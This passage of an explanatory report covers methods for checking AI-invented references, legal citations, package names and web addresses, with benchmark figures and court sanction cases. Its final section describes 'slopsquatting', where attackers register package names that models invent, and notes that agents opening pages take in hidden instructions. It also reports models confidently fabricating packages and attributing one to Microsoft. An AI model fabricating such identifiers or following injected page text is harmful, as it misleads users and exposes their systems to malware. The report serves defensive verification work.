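| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 91.6% | 16.1% |
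| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 91.1% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a lookup tool | 99.0% | 43.1% |
| bibtex-updater (a conventional program) | 82.0% | 5.1% |
| Two stages: bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% |

In tests from May 2026, giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 a lookup tool raised the share of good references it wrongly flagged from 12.7% to 43.1%. (The from-memory result in the table is from a later run, in September.) The rate rose because a model tends to flag a reference as soon as one search finds nothing, although every database lacks some real papers. Kim and colleagues reproduced the effect without a language model by searching three databases for each title. Flagging a reference if any one database lacked it gave a false positive rate of 72.9%. Flagging it only if all three lacked it cut that rate to 4.9%, but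 detection of bad references fell from 83.5% to 25.1%, because a real title with the wrong authors still turns up in a search.

The program bibtex-updater deals with both problems. It flags a reference if the databases agree that the work is missing, or if a record contradicts the details given. If it can neither flag nor confirm a reference, it returns "uncertain". In the two-stage design, only the uncertain references go to a language model, which can run up to five searches for each. The program settled 882 of the 1,119 references by itself and passed on 237. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 151 of those faulty and 2 sound, and left 84 undecided. The score in the table counts the undecided references as flagged.

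Kim and colleagues wrote bibtex-updater while developing the benchmark, so the program's checks partly mirror the errors in the test. They treat the two-stage result as an upper bound and leave it out of their ranking. Most of the faulty references were made by altering real ones. On a second set of references, the two-stage false positive rate was 5.8%.

The ranking also depends on what counts as a hallucination, and conferences have not agreed on a definition. If citing a real paper with the wrong details does not count, flagging such a citation is a false accusation, and bibtex-updater alone does better than the two-stage design.

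The language models' rates vary more than the table shows. Rewording the instructions changed a model's false positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. With the same instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of good references in May 2026 and 15.4% in September. Several models also wrongly flag papers more often when the papers are newer than their training data. Working from memory, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of papers from 2021 to 2023 and 76% of papers from 2024 and 2025. Anyone who relies on such a checker should measure its false positive rate on recent references known to be good, and do so again after every update.

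### Why most flags can be false alarms

A checker's precision, the share of its flags that are right, depends on how many of the references are wrong to begin with. As before, p is the prevalence, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Out of N references, the checker flags N·p·d wrong ones and N·(1 − p)·f correct ones. Dividing the justified flags by all flags gives:

precision = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

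Suppose that 1% of 10,000 references are wrong, which is within the range that Zhao and colleagues found across their four collections. The two-stage checker would flag 99 of the 100 wrong references and 366 of the 9,900 correct ones, so about 21% of its flags would be right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a lookup tool would also flag 99 of the wrong references, but it would flag 4,267 correct ones too, so about 2% of its flags would be right. Someone would have to follow up 465 flags from the two-stage checker, compared with 4,366 from Claude.

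The same formula gives very different results at other prevalences:

| Share of references that are wrong | Precision, two-stage | Precision, Sonnet 4.6 with lookup tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27% (PubMed Central, August 2025) | 7% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 5% | 58% | 11% |
| 30% | 92% | 50% |

Badalova and Mayr's test had a prevalence of 32%, which makes the tools' flags look more reliable than they would be at a lower prevalence. Nearly half of RefChecker's flags were correct in that test. With the same detection and false positive rates, fewer than 2% would be correct at a prevalence of 1%.

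Better detection can do little to increase the share of flags that are correct, because the best checkers already catch nearly every error. If 1% of references contain errors, even a checker that catches all of them needs a false positive rate as low as about 1% for half of its flags to be correct.

An author with a reading list from a chatbot is near the bottom of the table and can benefit from a fairly crude checker. A conference that screens thousands of finished papers is near the top. If it runs the two-stage checker on a paper with 40 real references, the checker raises 1.5 false alarms on average, and the paper has a 78% chance of at least one if the errors are independent. A conference that rejected papers because of a single flag would therefore reject most of its honest authors.

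### Following up flags by hand

Xu and colleagues used a program, CiteVerifier, to check 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers at eight conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025. It searched for each title in academic databases and then on the open web, and flagged the reference if no result was at least 90% similar. Sixteen research assistants then spent about a month checking the 2,530 flagged references, with at least two independent checks of each.

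Of the 2,530 flagged references, 1,301 were real publications and 490 pointed to websites, code and other non-academic sources. The remaining 739 were invalid. The team could not trace 603 of these, and the other 136 referred to real works but contained serious errors. The program wrongly flagged fewer than one correct reference in a thousand, but only 29% of its flags were right because invalid references were even rarer, at about one in 3,000.

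In a month's work, sixteen people found an average of 46 invalid references each. Starting from the flags still saved a great deal of labour, since nobody could have checked 2.2 million references by hand.

The team knows less about what the program missed. It checked a random sample of 400 references that the program had accepted, and all were valid. By the 3/n rule for audits, that puts the share of invalid references among those accepted below about 0.75%. In a collection of this size, 0.75% would be about 16,000 references, more than twenty times the number found, so the team cannot conclude from the sample that the program caught most of the invalid references. Xu and colleagues call their count a conservative lower bound.

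Some of the 603 untraceable references may also be real. One, on detecting tampered hardware, is cited only by the same group of researchers, and the team suspects it is an internal or restricted paper. But another, in a 2025 paper, looks much more like the work of a chatbot. It lists an article on watermarking code by "Alex Brown and James Wilson" in the "Journal of Software Engineering". The share of papers with an invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025, but the count alone cannot show how much of the rise is due to AI.

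### When the detector is wrong

İlter's work is the clearest case of an audit that wrongly flagged real references as fabricated. In January 2026 he reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. After a reader asked how this figure fitted with the paper's own breakdown of errors, İlter rechecked his data and in November published a correction that put the rate of fabricated references at 0.14%.

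The first audit used references extracted from PDF files. When the extraction software dropped the space after a DOI, the audit program treated the text that followed as part of the DOI, looked up the result and recorded the reference as a hallucination. It also counted pieces of tables and captions as references. For the second audit, İlter took the reference lists from the authors' source files. Of the 939 "phantom" citations in the first audit, 731 matched a reference in those files, and none of the 731 was fabricated. The other 208 matched no reference.

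The first audit had also missed the real fabrications. It extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, and those 16 contained nine of the 13 fabricated references that İlter eventually found among 9,012.

Nine of the 13 mix parts of a real publication with invented details. One has the correct arXiv number for *Self-Refine*, but has made-up authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. Looking up the number leads to a real paper on the right subject, which seems to confirm the reference. An automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine, partly because searching for an altered title often failed to find the real paper. İlter found the rest by reading the entries.

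İlter was the only person to make the final judgements, with help from an AI assistant, and he based most of them on the record the software had found instead of searching again. The new rate is therefore less certain than its narrow confidence interval (0.08% to 0.25%) suggests. His explanation of the false accusations is much better supported, because he traced each one.

The same objection is weaker against Zhao and colleagues. They too read many arXiv papers from PDFs, but garbled text was just as much of a problem before ChatGPT, so subtracting the pre-ChatGPT baseline removes most of its effect. A single-snapshot audit has no baseline to subtract, and neither does a conference that runs a detector on one batch of submissions. Kim and colleagues describe every flag as an accusation against a named author, and recommend using flags only to start a human review.

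### Who checks now, and what happens to offenders

References often go unchecked. In a survey of researchers by Xu and colleagues, which received 94 usable replies, 41.5% of respondents admitted copying ready-made reference entries without checking them. Among the 75 who used AI tools, 17% had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. The survey also included 30 reviewers, of whom 77% did not check references thoroughly and 80% had never suspected a fake one. If they came across a suspicious reference, 44% of respondents would verify it privately or ignore it rather than report it.

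The sample was small and partly recruited through social media. People also tend to overstate how careful they are, so their actual habits may be worse. Of the respondents, 91.5% held authors responsible for accurate references, and 70% strongly supported automatic checks when authors submit a paper.

Conferences began to act on this in 2026. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) ran an automatic checker on submissions and rejected any paper with confirmed invented references without further review. According to Kim and colleagues, ICLR also reported a significant false positive rate. Badalova and Mayr report that the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 papers it had already accepted. The ACL then issued a statement on rejecting such papers.

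arXiv went further and penalised the authors themselves. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for anyone who submits a paper with "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what a language model had written. The reasoning, which FlowingData (2026) quotes, is that nothing else in such a paper can be trusted. Dietterich's examples, according to 404 Media, include hallucinated references and remarks that a chatbot addressed to the author, such as an offer to make changes to a summary. Moderators must verify the evidence before arXiv imposes a ban, and authors can appeal, as TechSpot reports.

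This standard of proof protects authors from detector errors, provided that moderators search manually first. It also leaves out much of the problem, because many citation errors don't show that AI was used. A moderator can show that a cited paper does not exist, but a person could get a year wrong or omit an author without using AI, and citing a real paper that does not support the claim leaves no obvious sign of AI use.

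Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, explained the practice to CERN Courier (2026). An algorithm flags suspect papers, and readers can report any it misses. All co-authors normally share the penalty, unless someone added their names without consent. For a collaboration of thousands, arXiv leaves it to the group to identify and discipline the person who posted the paper. After the ban, arXiv accepts only peer-reviewed work from some authors, typically until they have submitted three such papers.

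Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Sigurðsson says there are plenty of possible tools, but testing and deploying them is difficult because they soon go out of date as AI models improve and authors adapt.

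## Checking legal citations

In June 2023 P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in Manhattan, imposed a $5,000 penalty over a brief in which two lawyers had cited court cases that ChatGPT made up. The case, *Mata v. Avianca*, was the first of its kind to attract wide attention. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that appeal courts still quote Castel's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database, lists ten invented cases in the *Mata* brief. The database held 2,334 entries by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

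### What the database counts

Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI, and discussed it more than in passing. He leaves out mere allegations, with some exceptions that he describes as judgement calls. An error that nobody noticed leads to no decision, so it rarely appears.

Many entries record only a warning. Vaquill, a legal data company, analysed the file on 12 October 2026, when it held 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them from the United States. Of the American entries, 885 concerned people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 158 of those 587 listed a sum of money (median $3,000), and 116 recorded a professional sanction.

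The database is strongest on the United States, where court documents are easier to get. A separate British list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Neither list gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI.

### Who files the errors

About 60% of the American entries come from people without a lawyer. For the rest, Riana Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examines the law firms behind 114 cases decided between June 2023 and October 2025. Of the 129 firms and public offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. The lawyer at fault acted for the plaintiff in 56% of cases and for the defendant in 31%. Only 34 cases named the AI tool, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT.

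These figures describe the typical offender, but they don't show that lawyers in small firms make more errors per filing, because small firms dominate the American profession and Pfefferkorn did not compare their share of the errors with their share of all filings. Her sample also includes two firms with more than 1,000 lawyers each, K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, and *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes hallucinations in filings by prominent firms as recently as April 2026.

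### Five kinds of error

An American case citation has several parts, and each can be wrong. In *United States v. Washington*, 715 F.3d 975, 985 (6th Cir. 2013), the case begins on page 975 of volume 715 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series, a published collection of decisions. The pincite, 985, is the page cited to support the lawyer's point. The parentheses contain the court, which is the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, and the year.

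*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson of Princeton University, sorts the errors found in real filings into five kinds. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy published a summary. The table applies the paper's categories to *Washington*. The first three examples are invented, and the last two come from a brief filed with the Sixth Circuit. The times are rough estimates, not measurements, for a person with access to the full opinion.

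| Error | Example | Check that finds it | Is a database lookup enough? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | 1715 F.3d 975 (the series ends at volume 999) | Looking up the volume and page | Usually | Under 1 minute |
| Name mismatch | *United States v. Anthony*, 715 F.3d 975 | Comparing the name with the record | Yes | Under 1 minute |
| Wrong page | "at 978", for a ruling on pages 983–84 | Opening the opinion at that page | No | 2 to 5 minutes |
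| Misquotation | Words in quotation marks that are not in the opinion | Searching the text of the opinion | No | 1 to 5 minutes |
| Misrepresented holding | "Reversed", where the court upheld the decision | Reading the relevant part of the opinion | No | 10 minutes to an hour |

The brief came from the lawyer for John Farris, whose sentence was increased because the trial judge found that he had led others in a drug crime. Citing page 985, the brief stated that the Sixth Circuit had reversed such an increase in *Washington*, holding that "simply facilitating the offense without exercising decision-making authority is insufficient".

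The citation passes the first two checks, because 715 F.3d 975 is a real decision and its name is *United States v. Washington*. It fails the third, because the quoted words are not on page 985. A text search doesn't find them elsewhere in the opinion either, so correcting the page number wouldn't be enough. The last check is the most damaging, because the court upheld the increase on pages 983–84, so the case helps the other side.

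Looking up 40 citations in a brief would take well under an hour. Reading the cases would take ten hours at 15 minutes each, and a hurried lawyer is most likely to skip the reading.

### When the lookup fails, or is not enough

CourtListener, a free database run by the non-profit Free Law Project, lets users look up one citation at a time on its website. Developers can check a whole brief against its more than 18 million citations. But a failed lookup does not prove a case is invented. Liu and colleagues collected 27,949 different citations from federal appeal briefs written before ChatGPT, and CourtListener lacked 2,854 of them, about 10%. Most of these used numbers that the commercial publishers Westlaw and Lexis assign to decisions.

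The checker should next search for the parties' names and the court's own case number. As with scholarly references, a mention in another document does not prove that the case exists. Invented cases now appear even in genuine judgments, because judges name them when they reprimand the filer for citing them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how legal databases display these invented cases.

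A search can also miss a genuine quotation, because lawyers often leave out words or change a capital letter and put the new letter in square brackets. It is best to search for a short, distinctive phrase from the middle of the quotation.

The Princeton list leaves out one important error, which is citing a real case that a later court has overturned. Finding that error takes a citator, a service that tracks how later decisions have treated a case. Hicks, who writes for the Free Law Project, says that citators come with paid subscriptions and that the organisation is still building a free one. She adds that an AI draft may concede a point the client did not need to, which is harder to catch. No database can reveal that, and only a lawyer who knows the client's case is likely to notice.

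Access to case law affects who can check a citation. Commercial services can charge up to $100 per search, and people without a lawyer, who are the most likely to file invented cases, are the least likely to have a subscription. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, and one tribunal there remarked that checking whether a case exists takes only a simple search. Liu and colleagues argue that American courts cannot reasonably assume that checking is this easy.

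### Can AI check filings for courts?

Liu and colleagues built a test from 1,000 excerpts of federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, and put errors of the five kinds into half of the excerpts. They added 300 statements in which older language models had described what a case decided, and checked each one by hand. Of the 4,499 citations in the collection, 1,107 contained an error.

They ran the checkers on 390 of these items. Each checker was an AI agent that could take up to 30 steps to search CourtListener and the web and to open and read opinions. The table shows how many of the errors the two strongest agents detected, and the precision of their flags.

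| | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name mismatch | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented holding | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| All errors | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% |

Some of the high scores probably overstate the agents' ability. The researchers created non-existent cases by citing series of law reports that do not exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". A chatbot is more likely to invent a case in a real series, which is harder to detect. The score for misrepresented holdings may also be too high, because more than half of those errors come from the 300 model-written statements. Of these, 258 were wrong, so an agent that marked every statement as wrong would do well on them.

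GPT-5 missed fewer errors than Claude Code, but about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. A quarter of the citations in the collection were wrong. If errors were rarer, a larger share of flags would be false alarms, as with scholarly references. Gaps in the CourtListener database caused some of the false alarms. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener searches did not find. GPT-5 flagged 25.0% of these and Claude Code flagged 10.9%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, flagged 65.9%.

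A court would also need the agent to handle much longer documents. The median excerpt contained two citations, yet GPT-5 ran out of steps on 29.5% of the excerpts. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations.

In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu and colleagues suggest that courts screen documents at or before filing, so that clerks spend less time searching for cases that do not exist. The test supports using an agent to flag citations for a clerk to check, but not to reject filings. GPT-5 found more than ten errors that the people who wrote the original briefs had missed, such as "216 F.3d 659" for "276 F.3d 659".

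The Princeton group attributes the poor results on page numbers to missing information, since many free copies of opinions do not show the official page numbers. A second experiment suggests this only partly explains them. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave 14 model configurations the text of the cited page. The models caught 93% to 100% of citations in which he had substituted an unrelated case. When he changed only the page number, they caught 37% to 61% of errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

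The models tended to accept a page because it discussed the right subject, even if it did not support the sentence. Some of the supposed errors may have been harmless, because a neighbouring page can make the same point. Three legal analysts who labelled a small sample agreed with Verma's answers 84% to 88% of the time. Disagreement at that rate would explain some of the misses on court opinions, but not most of them.

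### Legal research tools

Publishers sell AI tools that search their own collections of law, which should prevent most invented cases. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues found that such tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, and lawyers and courts still quote those figures. The tools have changed since, and later tests used different tasks, so there is no comparable newer figure.

The closest successor is *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), which tested tools from Westlaw and Lexis on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the American states. Westlaw's tool answered 58% correctly and Lexis's 64%, compared with 50% for answering "yes" every time.

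Only half of the laws that Westlaw's tool reported were in the answer key, while the Lexis tool found 29% of the laws in the key. A lawyer should therefore be wary when Westlaw's tool reports a law or when the Lexis tool doesn't.

Both scores may be somewhat too low. The Westlaw tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut the background information. The answer key, which government lawyers had compiled over several months, also had gaps. Correcting it raised the accuracy of the researchers' own tool from 83% to 92%, but they did not make the same correction for the commercial tools.

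An October 2025 test by the benchmarking company Vals AI compared AI legal research tools with a group of lawyers. According to Alexi, which makes one of the tools, its product scored 80% for accuracy on 200 research questions and the lawyers scored 71%. The lawyers' score shows that research without AI also contains errors. The market leaders did not take part, according to *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*.

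### What courts require and punish

Since 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a court filing in Florida, lawyer or not, has vouched that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The Supreme Court of Florida (2026) added these words to rule 2.515 and listed penalties that include a reprimand, legal costs, contempt and dismissal of the case. Under the same rule, signers state only to the best of their knowledge that there are good grounds for the document, but they vouch for the citations without that qualification.

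Florida's rule clearly covers non-existent cases, and "accurately cited" should cover names, pages and quotations. It is less clear that the rule covers misrepresented holdings. The court also barred Florida's lower courts from requiring people to disclose AI use, so the duty is the same whatever tool the signer used. New York's rule does mention AI, and requires those who use it to understand its limits and keep fictitious authorities out of their filings, according to Black (2026), in *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*.

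The brief that misused *Washington* was filed in the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026). The judges became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results", after Westlaw's AI tool. They then found three invented quotations and two misrepresented holdings. The lawyer, who had practised for 40 years without being disciplined, explained that a staff member had used CoCounsel to write a first draft. He had then worked on the draft for six hours without checking its sources.

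All the authorities the lawyer cited were real, but the court held that this did not excuse him. It refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. His client, Farris, was not at fault but had to wait for a new lawyer to file new briefs.

A lawyer's honesty when questioned about a filing affects the penalty. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit (2026) ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 because she had not verified an AI-drafted brief and "was not forthcoming" when the court asked about it. The judges said a franker answer would probably have reduced the sanction. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit fined the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. According to Vaquill, that court also said that disclosing the use of AI and apologising might have led to a lighter penalty.

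Anyone correcting a legal document that contains fake cases or quotations has to find support for each sentence again, or take the sentence out. In the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers deleted the fake cases from a document but kept the statements of law those cases had supposedly supported. The judge called this a cover-up, and the sums against the lawyers, including legal fees, reached $110,204. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a similar mistake in *Leiske v. Kidd*, where a Delaware lawyer removed the quotation marks around invented quotations but left the false statements.

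### Do sanctions deter?

The number of American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by early October. Some judges have concluded that light penalties do not work. But the count could rise even if sanctions make each user more careful, because it also depends on how many people use AI, how often it makes mistakes, and how often someone notices and a judge writes about it.

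AI use has grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law students on summer placements used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. That increase could not explain the jump in cases by itself, although the survey didn't measure how much more each student used AI. Detection has probably also improved, because judges now know what to look for and Charlotin has automated part of his search.

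The latest figures seem to show a decline. Charlotin recorded 462 cases worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He credits better AI models and tools, not sanctions.

The decline may not be real, because Charlotin finds many decisions late. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 entries from before 2026. But Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported only about 712 entries in the database at the end of December 2025. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, he has since added around 230 older decisions, an increase of a third. An increase of only 23% would bring the third quarter of 2026 level with the current figure for the first.

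The evidence on whether models have improved is also mixed. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight successive versions of the model behind free ChatGPT. About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 versions were invented or had the wrong case name. The share fell to 1.23% for versions of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The newest models tested were from late 2025, so the results don't show whether better models explain the 2026 figures.

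Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves gives a rough test of whether sanctions deter lawyers. Lawyers can lose their licence and are more likely to hear about earlier penalties, so their share of the cases should fall if sanctions strongly deter them. In Pfefferkorn's data from October 2025, lawyers accounted for about 42% of American cases involving either group. A year later, their share was 40%. This small drop gives little support for strong deterrence, although it could hide an effect if lawyers' use of AI grew faster than that of people representing themselves.

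Lawyers are not always careful, even after a recent reprimand. Masnick (2026) reported in June that lawyers caught citing fake cases had filed a corrected brief with more fake cases. A better test of deterrence would compare error rates in random samples of filings from Florida and from states without a rule like Florida's, before and after June 2026. This would also count errors that no judge noticed.

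### Errors by prosecutors and judges

Opponents and judges, who are supposed to catch the errors a filer misses, make the same errors. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a government lawyer's response contained invented quotations and misstated what several cases had decided. The plaintiff pointed this out in his reply, and the judge confirmed it.

In Britain a senior prosecutor cited a non-existent case to the High Court, apparently after reading an AI answer during an internet search. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

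An error by a judge is more serious, because other people may rely on the decision before anyone notices. Charlotin's database lists a January 2026 decision from the High Court of Andhra Pradesh, in India, under "Judge" and records four fabricated cases. Pfefferkorn warns that invented cases can also enter judgments from the lawyers' briefs. So a checker who finds a case mentioned in a judgment still needs to open the case itself.

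Some errors are found only because an outsider checks. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a federal court in Kansas warned a self-represented man about AI but did not determine whether his brief contained invented material. Charlotin later ran his own automatic checker on the brief and reported at least two hallucinations and several misrepresentations.

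## Checking package names, web addresses and codes

Some identifiers, such as package names, take effect as soon as a computer receives them, whereas an opponent or a judge has time to look up an invented court case before it does harm. To install a package, which is a bundle of ready-made code, a programmer types a command and the package's name. A package manager then downloads whatever a public registry holds under that name. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Some packages run code during installation and others run when a program loads them, so a malicious one can copy the passwords on a machine before anyone has read its code, and uninstalling it doesn't undo the theft.

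AI coding agents leave even less time for checking, because they write the install command and run it themselves. *PackMonitor* (2026) warns that an attacker's code may then run wherever the agent runs, steal data and reach connected systems. Web addresses carry a similar risk, because a browser loads a page before the reader can judge it, and an agent that opens the page also takes in any instructions hidden in the text. People therefore have to check package names and web addresses before anything is installed or opened.

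### How often models invent package names

In 2024 Joseph Spracklen and colleagues collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, by the independent researcher Aleksandr Churilov, repeats the test with the same questions on five newer models. They produced 199,840 answers in April 2026, and Churilov rechecked the package names in November.

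| Model | Package mentions that were invented | Answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4-mini is worst on one measure and best on the other because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the questions. The lowest rate is almost the same as the lowest in 2024 (3.59%, for GPT-4 Turbo). The clearest change is that DeepSeek, the only open model in the group, no longer does much worse than the commercial ones.

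The questions have been public since January 2025, so the models' training data may include them, which would make the measured rates too low. On the other hand, Churilov did not test agents that can query a registry while they work, which may invent fewer names.

All five models invented the same 104 package names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. More than half of these are one character away from the name of a real package. Because models can invent the same names, asking a second model whether a package exists is a weak check. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) gave a larger Llama model 85 questions that a smaller one had failed, and the larger model failed 71 of them.

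Reading the answer closely does not help much either. In one example from *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a user asked for help with a JavaScript package that does not exist. Sixteen of 17 models went along with the request, and DeepSeek V3.2 supplied an install command, a list of options and a security tip. MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest error rate in the study, attributed another non-existent package to Microsoft. *Refusing the Impossible* points out that falsely attributing a package to a vendor removes the reader's reason to check the registry.

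### Checking against the live registry

Earlier versions of Churilov's study put the rates at 4.6% to 6.1%. He had compared the names with lists of packages saved in 2025, so packages published after that looked invented. A larger error arose because the name used to install a Python package can differ from the name used to load it. For example, a programmer installs PyYAML but loads it with "import yaml". The earlier versions counted many correct lines like this as invented packages.

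For Claude Haiku 4.5, the corrections removed 296 of the 1,394 names first counted as invented. Of those removed, 189 were import names of real packages and 51 were packages that already existed when the model answered. Most of the rest were strings that no registry would accept as a name. The rate of invented names fell by about a fifth for every model, and the list of names that all five models invented shrank from 127 to 104.

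The new method has four steps, which also suit an organisation that wants to measure its own error rate:

1. Separate the names in install commands from the names in import lines. Translate an import name into the package name before looking it up, but never translate a name in an install command, because the package manager will fetch exactly what it says.
2. Look up each name on the live registry in two independent ways.
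3. Repeat both lookups at least 12 hours later. Count the package as missing only if all four lookups report that it does not exist, and record errors and timeouts as "unknown".
4. If the package exists, compare its creation date with the date of the model's answer. A package created afterwards did not exist when the model named it.

The last step matters because registries change. Someone who repeats the audit a year later with a simple lookup could count an invented name as a real package if it has since been registered.

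### When the lookup succeeds for the wrong reason

If a model invents a package name that nobody has registered, the install command returns an error. Once someone registers the name, the command succeeds, so an attacker can publish malware under a name that models often invent and wait for people to install it. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with the term for this attack, "slopsquatting".

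Attackers do register invented package names, though rarely so far. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names, or about 1%, within roughly six months. One of the 25 packages held malware, which npm removed. Two were empty or only reserved the name, and he did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Researchers and defenders also register such names to keep attackers out, so 1% is not the rate of attacks.

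His list of 104 shared names had been public by accident for those six months, yet people registered only one of them, or about 1%. The rate for the unpublished names was about the same. With so few registrations, the comparison could have revealed only a large effect of publication.

The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had once hosted malware. The ten packages on PyPI are gone. npm had replaced the other 13 with harmless placeholders, so looking up one of those names still finds a package, even though the original was malicious.

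Raj and Sahu's detector raised 179 flags, often several for the same name, and about half were for packages that already existed on PyPI. One was "skimage", although the well-known image library installs as "scikit-image". This does not show that half of all invented names are traps, because more than a third of the test questions were designed to provoke invented names, the models were small ones that run on a user's own computer, and nobody inspected each flagged package. At least one, "taskgraph", belongs to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox.

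Other registries have the same problem. In *Importing Phantoms*, Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) noted that the "langchain" package in the Ruby registry did not appear to come from the LangChain project, whose official package was "langchainrb". They also found a placeholder that a security engineer had registered under a plausible name, with a description telling anyone who installed it that they had failed to check ChatGPT's output.

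### Checks beyond existence

For a package, the match check determines whether the name belongs to the project the programmer wants. The most direct way is to find the project's official website or code repository without using the AI's link, and copy the install command from there. Other checks help when that is too slow or when the check must be automated.

| Check | Warning sign | What it misses |
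|---|---|---|
| Creation date | Someone first published the package recently, or after the model's training data ends | Traps set earlier, and old packages that have changed hands |
| Maintainer | An unknown publisher with no other packages | Attackers who take over a trusted publisher's account |
| Source repository | No link, or a link to a project that never mentions the package | Attackers who build a convincing repository |
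| Approved list | The name is not on the organisation's list | A malicious update to an approved package |
| Pinned version | The file differs from the exact version and fingerprint recorded earlier | A package that was already malicious when someone recorded it |

Krishna and colleagues counted a package as invented if it was first registered after the model's training data ended, since the model could not have learned about it. This rule works for a model without search, but an agent that searches the web can correctly recommend a package published last week.

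Software can check a package's maintainers and repository, but a determined attacker can prepare for these checks. In Raj and Sahu's detector, the number of maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link supplied 82% of the signal. A hand-written rule using only these two facts did as well as their trained classifier. But PyPI's public data usually omits the number of maintainers, new packages from honest developers look suspicious, and anyone can add a link to someone else's repository. Raj and Sahu did not test the detector against attackers who fill in these details.

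An approved list is the strongest of these checks for a coding agent, because it can block an installation before any code runs. A reviewer still has to apply the other checks when adding a package to the list. Pinning then ensures that every machine installs the same file the reviewer approved. Running the agent in an isolated environment without passwords limits the damage if a bad package gets through.

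### Web addresses

If an AI invents a page on a real website, the link usually leads to an error message. An invented domain name (the part of the address that identifies the site) is more dangerous because anyone can register it and control what visitors see. Before opening an unfamiliar domain, a checker can look up its registration date and search separately for the organisation's official site.

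A dead link from an AI system may point to a real page that has since disappeared, so Rao and colleagues counted a dead link as invented only if the Internet Archive had no copy. If there is a copy, the checker can read the old text. About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research tool had once worked, but none of those from four other OpenAI models with search had an archived copy.

A more recent study suggests that invented addresses are now uncommon in ordinary use. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or DeepSeek donated by 613 people. Using the same archive test, the researchers classed only 1% to 2% of cited addresses as invented.

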